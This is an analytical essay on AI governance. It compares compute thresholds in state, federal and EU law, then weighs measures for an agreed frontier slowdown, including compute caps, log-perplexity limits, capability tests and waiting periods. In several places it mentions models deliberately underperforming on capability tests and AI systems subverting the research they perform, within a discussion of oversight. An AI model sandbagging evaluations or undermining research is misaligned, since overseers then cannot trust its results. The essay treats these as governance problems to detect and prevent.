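A threshold that hardly any model reaches when lawmakers choose it can cover a large part of the industry a few years later. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that there are now a handful and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, which would mean the number nearly doubles every year. The law journal article reports that the compute used to train leading models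 grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If a developer's largest training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP today and that figure grows fourfold a year, the developer would pass the American threshold in about 20 months.

Falling computing prices also bring smaller companies within the scope of laws that use compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. They cite research in which the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $35 million 2.1 years later.

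By contrast, a threshold in dollars becomes more lenient in terms of compute as compute gets cheaper, even if no one amends it. New York's $100 million would have paid for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at Heim and Koessler's price, and would pay for 2.9 × 10²⁶ once the amount of compute a dollar buys had doubled.

Regulators can change a fixed threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on their aim. To cover models of a given capability, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient, and to cover only the leading models, they should raise it as the largest runs grow. Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months, as the law journal article reports for language models, and the largest runs grow fourfold a year. After three years, a threshold that began at 10²⁶ should be about 6 × 10²⁴ under the first aim and 6.4 × 10²⁷, about a thousand times higher, under the second.

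Heim and Koessler think the threshold might also rise as people learn which models are harmless, or as society gets better at coping with AI. The European Commission can amend the EU figure. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but it can't change them itself.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler regard training compute as a very crude measure of risk. More compute generally reduces a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors generally mean greater capability, and greater capability generally means more risk. Each of these links is loose, so the overall link between compute and risk is looser still. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5.

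Their reasons for using compute anyway are largely practical. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, so safety duties can apply while the model is still in training. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model's design. The measure is also hard to cheat, since using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they come too late to trigger duties during training, and a company or even a model could deliberately underperform on them. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

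Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely. Capability tests and risk assessments would then determine what precautions the developer must take, and a developer whose model proved harmless could drop any precautions it had already taken. Other regulators use simple measures in the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a pollutant exceeds a certain concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. The EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

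There is also a case for supervising the companies that invest most in compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of greater compute efficiency. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so more people could afford the same performance. Greater efficiency also gives the largest investors more performance for their money, so they generally stay ahead and are the first to encounter new capabilities, including dangerous ones. If governments require these companies to report what they find, others have time to prepare before the capabilities spread.

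The argument is strongest for harms that depend on the most capable model. It fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, because OpenAI probably ranks first on both compute and capability, while Google DeepMind is close behind on compute but far behind on capability records. Pilz and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that everyone has equal access to better methods. A company that discovers a much better method and keeps it secret could reach a dangerous capability before its larger rivals. The warning time can also disappear if a leading developer publishes its model's weights.

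### Objections to compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. One of its examples is Aya 23, a language model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. It also cites an estimate that improvements made after training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, twice the American threshold.

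Hooker argues that nobody has justified choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number, and that the science to do so doesn't exist. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's errors on text, but they are much worse at predicting when the model will acquire a particular ability, such as helping to design a weapon. A count of operations also doesn't reflect precautions, so two models with the same training compute are on the same side of the threshold even if only one has had safety training.

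The counting rules also leave gaps. Hooker points out that many products combine several models, and the rules she examined did not specify whether to add up the models' compute. The Biden order's threshold for biology applied only to models trained *primarily* on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping that data below half of the total.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. A filter can be wrong about many models and still save regulators a lot of work. Suppose ten of 1,000 models are dangerous, and eight of those ten are among the 50 models above the threshold. Regulators then find eight dangerous models by testing 50 instead of 1,000, and the tests clear the other 42. This answers the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, but the two dangerous models below the threshold still go untested. The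 number of such models is likely to grow as training becomes more efficient. The European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify a smaller model as risky, but the American definitions have no such exception.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a moving one. Regulators would combine several measures, including compute, into an index of risk and examine the top 5–10% of models each year. They would always have current models to examine and a fairly predictable amount of work. But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be examined, because that would depend on what its rivals released. The number examined would also depend on how many models were released, not on how dangerous they had become.

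Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, one of the companies such laws regulate, describe three newer problems in a joint article. The first is that some compute improves a model far more than other compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, which they believe it was built on, scored 48%. They think the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. A rule that counts all operations equally would give the two models nearly the same total.

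The second problem is that developers use compute for things that most rules leave out. For example, a large model can teach a smaller one, and the usual count for the small model excludes the compute that went into its teacher. DistilBERT, an early small model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Developers also train separate models to grade answers and use models to write training data. The EU counts the compute used to write training data, but the Biden order didn't. A developer can therefore keep a model's count below the threshold by moving some of the work to other models, which weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that the measure is hard to cheat.

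Finally, a model can do more when it has more time to think or tools such as a web browser, neither of which adds to its training compute. A threshold based only on training compute will miss these gains, however carefully the rules define training.

Even so, the joint article doesn't recommend abandoning compute thresholds. It argues that developers can roughly plan their compute in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and the largest spenders will probably keep producing the most advanced capabilities. It also recommends research into better measures and more testing of models.

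The disagreement over fine-tuning shows how quickly this advice can become outdated. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the first and largest stage of training, partly because fine-tuning a large model usually added about 1% more compute, and at most about 14%. The joint article later reported that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. California and the EU count later training too, which now looks like the better choice.

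### Regulating the company

The joint article also suggests that governments could regulate whole organisations, which would avoid having to define which compute belongs to a model. For example, a law could cover every company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. The company's duties would then apply to all its models, including small ones and ones it never releases.

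Research spending includes work that the training compute of a released model does not count. OpenAI's research and training compute cost around $5 billion in 2024, and Anthropic's compute for everything except serving customers cost at least $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would cover both companies by a wide margin, whatever the size of their latest training run.

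The same threshold would probably cover the rich company in the table, since a leading developer with $10 billion in revenue is likely to spend that much on research. But it would miss the start-up, whose one large run cost $140 million. A law could cover both by applying to any company that passed either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. The American laws, by contrast, impose their heaviest duties only on companies that pass two thresholds.

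Spending has problems of its own. The same research costs less in a country with lower salaries, and a developer whose cloud provider is also an investor might get its chips at a discount. Regulators would need to decide whether Meta's work on recommending posts and advertisements counts as AI research, and whether to count safety research. If safety research counted, a company near the threshold could avoid regulation by cutting its safety team. If it didn't, companies would have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

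The state laws already regulate the company to some extent. Their revenue threshold applies to a company and its affiliates, and a large frontier developer must describe how it protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. But a company has these duties only if it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company that reached the frontier with smaller runs would have none of them.

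### Why no law uses growth

None of these laws uses the growth of a company's compute as a threshold. California's criteria for revising its definitions suggest some reasons. The Department of Technology must consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law will apply to it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can check it. A growth factor does badly on all three because it requires two reliable measurements a year apart, and an error in either can change whether the law covers the company.

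Suppose a law covered every developer whose compute more than quadrupled in a year. On Epoch AI's medians for 2025, it would cover Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google DeepMind, which used more compute than Anthropic. Meta's laboratory would be right at the threshold. If regulators instead relied on the estimate based on OpenAI's spending, the law would not cover OpenAI.

Companies could also avoid a growth threshold by changing the timing of their purchases. A company that planned to go from 1 million chips to 5 million in December could install half of the new chips that month and the rest in January. Its fleet would grow by a factor of 3 in the first year, to 3 million, and if it bought no more, by a factor of less than 1.7 in the second. It would stay within the limit in both years and still reach 5 million chips only a few weeks later than planned.

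Lawmakers could exempt small companies so that buying a first cluster wouldn't make a start-up count as the most dangerous developer in the country, but the measurement and timing problems would remain. A rule that combined size and growth would also stop covering a very large developer as soon as its growth slowed, even if it was still building the most capable models.

Under the state laws, new duties arise from changes in models rather than in companies. A large frontier developer must provide a new summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. If it releases four new models in a year, it must provide four summaries, even if its compute hasn't grown.

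## Which measure could developers be held to in an agreed slowdown?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Amodei (2026) took up the idea two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", partly because AI has started to speed up AI research. Such an agreement needs a measure that every party accepts, because a company that slows down falls behind any rival that only claims to have slowed down.

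Without an agreed measure, it is hard to tell whether even Anthropic is slowing down. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's finding, from earlier that month, that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic was therefore slowing down as measured by the date of its next training run, but speeding up as measured by what its models can do. One critic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, accuses the company of presenting a missed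 schedule as restraint.

A measure that could settle such disputes would have to pass five tests:

- It tracks the harm, so a developer within the limit really is less dangerous than one beyond it.
- It can be traced to one developer. A figure for the whole industry may show that somebody has sped up, but not who.
- Outsiders can check it without relying on the developer's word.
- It arrives in time, ideally before a dangerous model has finished training and at the latest before anyone puts it to work.
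- It is hard to game, meaning that a developer can't improve its figure without also reducing the danger.

### A cap on compute growth

An older proposal would let compute grow by at most 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold. At that limit, compute would double every 18 months and grow tenfold in five years. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, or 0.65 orders of magnitude.

The cap's effect would depend heavily on whether it applied to each developer's own compute or set a common ceiling on the size of a training run, rising by a factor of 1.6 each year. A common ceiling that started at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would reach about 2 × 10²⁷ after three years. A developer whose largest run took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the speculative estimate for GPT-5, could quadruple the size of its runs every year for more than two years before the ceiling affected it.

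Neither version of the cap limits training efficiency. If efficiency doubles every nine months, it grows 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute under the cap would then still grow fourfold a year (1.6 × 2.5), compared with tenfold for a developer whose compute quadruples each year.

A cap might do more than this suggests, because developers also need compute for the experiments that produce efficiency gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the model this implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. Cutting compute growth from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to 0.2 would then cut the horizon's growth rate to a third, so a horizon that had been doubling every six months would double every 18 months.

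But the model assumes that AI can't set off runaway software improvement without more compute, and many supporters of pacing fear that it can. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This doesn't refute the model, since Anthropic also needs compute for experiments and for running its AI assistants, but it does suggest that a cap on training runs alone could miss an acceleration like this one.

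Compute does better on the other tests because outsiders can estimate it before a developer trains anything. Measured growth in compute is less reliable, though. The gap between Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 is more than half the growth permitted in a year, on a logarithmic scale.

A cap on each developer's growth would also reward buying chips before it took effect. Every extra chip in the baseline would entitle a developer to four chips three years later. The cap might not restrict anyone for long, either. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow anyway, because investors will hesitate to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once and larger projects take longer to build.

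Developers could instead agree on how to divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that each company spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. At the end of 2025, 5% of OpenAI's compute was equivalent to 87,000 H100 chips, less than its entire fleet two years earlier. OpenAI could still earn money from the compute that serves customers.

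This gives developers a reason to disguise research as something else. For example, a company could sell computing to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data, and then buy the data. AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. To stop them from passing off capability research as safety research, it would require them to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that cheated would be paying for research that its competitors could use for free. But companies would also keep their most advanced code out of such projects, which could make the safety research less useful. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

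### A limit on log-perplexity

In a post published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of the model itself. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity "and other measurements", and commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

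A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability assigned to the token that actually came next).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score −ln(0.5), or 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI measures the score on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The last column below gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right tokens, calculated from the published scores assuming natural logarithms.

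| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| An OpenAI model that solved open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A developer can track the measure throughout pretraining, before teaching the model to reason at length or act as an agent. It reflects better methods as well as more chips. A METR employee quoted in thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, considers it much better than compute alone for that reason, because efficiency seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

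It is less clear how well the score tracks the harm. Pachocki bases his case on abilities that appeared as the score fell. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and it got groundbreaking results once it switched to the model that scored about 0.76. But he acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.7. Mowshowitz adds that almost everything about AI improves over time, so the score would fall as mathematics improved even if neither caused the other. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who note that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

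The largest gap in log-perplexity as a measure is that it doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, which came out between them, scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has mattered more again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now than it was in 2024.

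Pachocki also cautions that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the error that a better model could still remove, but if it is 0.30, the same step removes only 13%. Two equally spaced limits could therefore allow very different amounts of progress.

### Comparing scores between developers

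Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes, where a byte is roughly one character of English text or code. Another scores 0.70 with tokens that average 3 bytes. We can compare them by converting to bits per byte:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2).

The first model gets 0.80 ÷ (4 × 0.693) = 0.29, and the second gets 0.70 ÷ (3 × 0.693) = 0.34. The second model is therefore the worse predictor. Its log-perplexity per token is lower only because it divides the text into more pieces, each easier to predict. An agreed limit of 0.75 per token would stop the worse model and let the better one continue.

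Developers could exploit this by using longer tokens. If the first model used tokens of 5 bytes and predicted the text equally well, its log-perplexity would rise from 0.80 to 1.00, about the same as GPT-3.5's. A limit in bits per byte would prevent this.

Microsoft's score is comparable with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said this was a special case. He suggested that developers may need to report bits per byte in future and find other test data. Some observers also question comparisons among OpenAI's own models, since OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

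The result also depends on the test data. OpenAI's test consists of code, which a model trained mostly on prose will predict badly even if it is very capable in other ways. The code is also private, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's help.

A limit also reverses the usual incentive to tune models to score well, because a developer that wants to keep going benefits from a bad score. The developer could leave some of its code out of pretraining and train on it later, or put more effort into reasoning and other later training that the score doesn't capture. The model could then be just as dangerous with a worse log-perplexity.

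No limit exists yet, and Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that he also did not say what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic or the developers of open-weight models would accept such a cap. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own scores, but notes that securities law may prevent this until 14 December because the company has just sold shares to the public.

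### Capability evaluations

Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations to perplexity, according to thezvi, which complains that Anthropic hasn't named a concrete alternative. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is consistent with this preference, because it requires stronger safeguards when models reach particular capability and risk thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also focused on capabilities in his first essay, where he defined the problem as the pace at which companies improve "the capabilities of AI models".

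For verification, however, Amodei relies more on people than on a number, and he called embedded evaluators the key step for checking any commitment to pacing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that they can check in detail whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Common Dreams reports that the proposals include safety thresholds a company would have to meet before advancing its models.

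Capability tests are more closely tied to harm than compute or perplexity is. A test of whether a model can break into a network measures something people fear, and its result includes gains from reasoning and tools. But the results come only after training, when researchers inside the company may already be using the model.

An agreement would also have to cover models that developers keep to themselves. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress had hardly accelerated, apart from one jump. The steady acceleration appears only when its unreleased models are included, which raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9 times. Elon Musk has said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public,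 and a limit on released models would reward them for doing so.

Even with access to internal models, evaluators would struggle to enforce a speed limit. If an agreement allowed each developer to improve at no more than 1.6 times its earlier rate, METR's best estimate would put Anthropic well over the limit, but its confidence interval starts at 1.5, so the company could plausibly argue that it had complied. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. Progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, making the acceleration look larger than it is. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement.

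A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which would bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI auditors to search the developer's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

In the long term, the group would prefer to limit the danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, and a law might cap it at 1% a month. If three companies were at that cap and their risks were independent, the combined chance of catastrophe would pass 40% in about 17 months. The group admits that this is an enormous risk, but assumes that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk.

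Unlike the other limits, a risk limit would reward precautions as well as delay. A company could comply by using a less efficient but safer design. But no one can check a risk estimate against experience, and companies would press the assessors for lower numbers. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute rule that applies equally to everyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own, and he worries that other companies could likewise treat risk reports to the government as a formality.

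### How much of the research AI does

An agreed slowdown could also limit the part of the acceleration that AI causes. METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. The new rate is about 1.9 times the old one, so AI added about 0.7 times the old rate and other causes added 0.2. METR considers both the 80% share and the speed-up very uncertain, and its wider range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If AI's share is 80% across that range, AI added between 0.24 and 1.6 times the old rate. With estimates this rough, no limit on AI's contribution would be enforceable.

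Staff surveys are no better. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. If a limit depended on such polls, employees would soon learn to give lower answers.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and argue that none is sufficient alone. Some are fairly easy to collect, such as the number of researchers, how a company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour. Others concern supervision, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems subvert the research they are doing. If AI were making more of the important decisions while defects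 in its work were also rising, the company would be losing control of its research, even if neither trend was alarming by itself.

Some of these measures would be bad targets for a limit. A company that had to report every act of subversion would have a reason not to look for any. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could protect trade secrets by collecting reports confidentially and perhaps publishing only industry totals. Those totals may be enough to warn the public, but nobody could use them to hold one developer to a promise.

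METR's study of Anthropic had the same problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

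A waiting period does not require measuring automation. Anthropic now waits 14 days before a newly trained frontier model can help with research on future models, according to Freedom Bunker, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. AI Futures Project suggests about nine months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. With a 90-day wait, its researchers could have used the July model for this research by the end of October, but they could not use the latest model until around the turn of the year. With a nine-month wait, they could not use even the July model until April 2027.

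The delay matters most if AI is speeding up research. If each new model does little to help build the next one, waiting barely slows the company down, so sceptics have less reason to object. With a long delay, the public would often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, and outsiders would have time to find its faults.

Auditors can check a date more easily than a productivity gain, but they would have to agree on when training ended. A company that updates a model every week could claim that the original model is nine months old. Anthropic's rule also exempts safety work, which gives researchers a reason to label other work as safety research. AI Futures Project would drop such exemptions if companies abused them, although that would keep the best models away from safety researchers.

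### Whom each limit would stop first

Which developer has to slow down first depends on the measure. The table shows how each kind of limit would affect the five large developers, based on the estimates in earlier sections and assuming the parties set the limit just low enough to stop one company.

| Limit on | Developer it would stop first |
|---|---|
| Growth in the developer's own compute | Anthropic, with 5.7-fold growth in 2025 |
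| Total compute owned | Google, with 5.0 million H100e |
| Total compute used | Probably OpenAI, with 1.74 million H100e |
| Size of a training run | SpaceXAI, unless a rival has secretly done a larger run than Grok 4's |
| Share of compute kept for research | Probably Anthropic, which spent at most 27% of its compute bill on customers in early 2026 |
| Log-perplexity | OpenAI, but only it and Microsoft have published scores |
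| Best capability score | OpenAI, on the scores of early September 2026 |
| Yearly rise in the developer's own capability score | Meta, with 22 points in the year to August 2026 |
| Use of new models in research | The developer whose newest models help it most, which nobody has compared |

A cap on growth preserves the existing ranking of developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both grown by a factor of 1.6 from the end of 2025, Anthropic would still have had 68% of OpenAI's compute a year later, but the gap would have widened from about 0.55 million to 0.9 million H100e. A newcomer could never catch up. The cap would suit a large company whose growth was already slowing, but a fast-growing company would have good reason to refuse it.

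A fixed ceiling has the opposite effect, because it stops the leader while everyone else catches up. Suppose developers had agreed in September 2026 not to exceed GPT-6 Astra's 167 points on the ECI. Meta was about 12 points below that, and at its recent pace it would have reached the ceiling in a little over six months. The critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suspects that Anthropic wants this because a speed limit would force competitors to wait for it. The suspicion makes sense for a ceiling but not for a cap on growth, which would have restricted Anthropic more than any of its large rivals in 2025. A waiting period falls between the two, because every company would wait equally long but the leader would lose more if its lead came from using its newest model before anyone else had one as good. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so 90 days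 could be most of a lead.

None of these limits applies to a developer outside the agreement, and the law Amodei proposes would cover only American companies. AI Futures Project expects it to slow Chinese developers somewhat anyway, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. IFP recommends that the United States use its official talks with China to prepare ways to verify a wider agreement.

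Two measures together would be harder to game than either alone. A developer that moved its effort from pretraining to reasoning could stay within a log-perplexity limit, but its capability scores would rise. If it also trained the model to fail the capability tests, its compute records would still show the extra training. An auditor who saw a large training run with no apparent improvement would know to investigate it.
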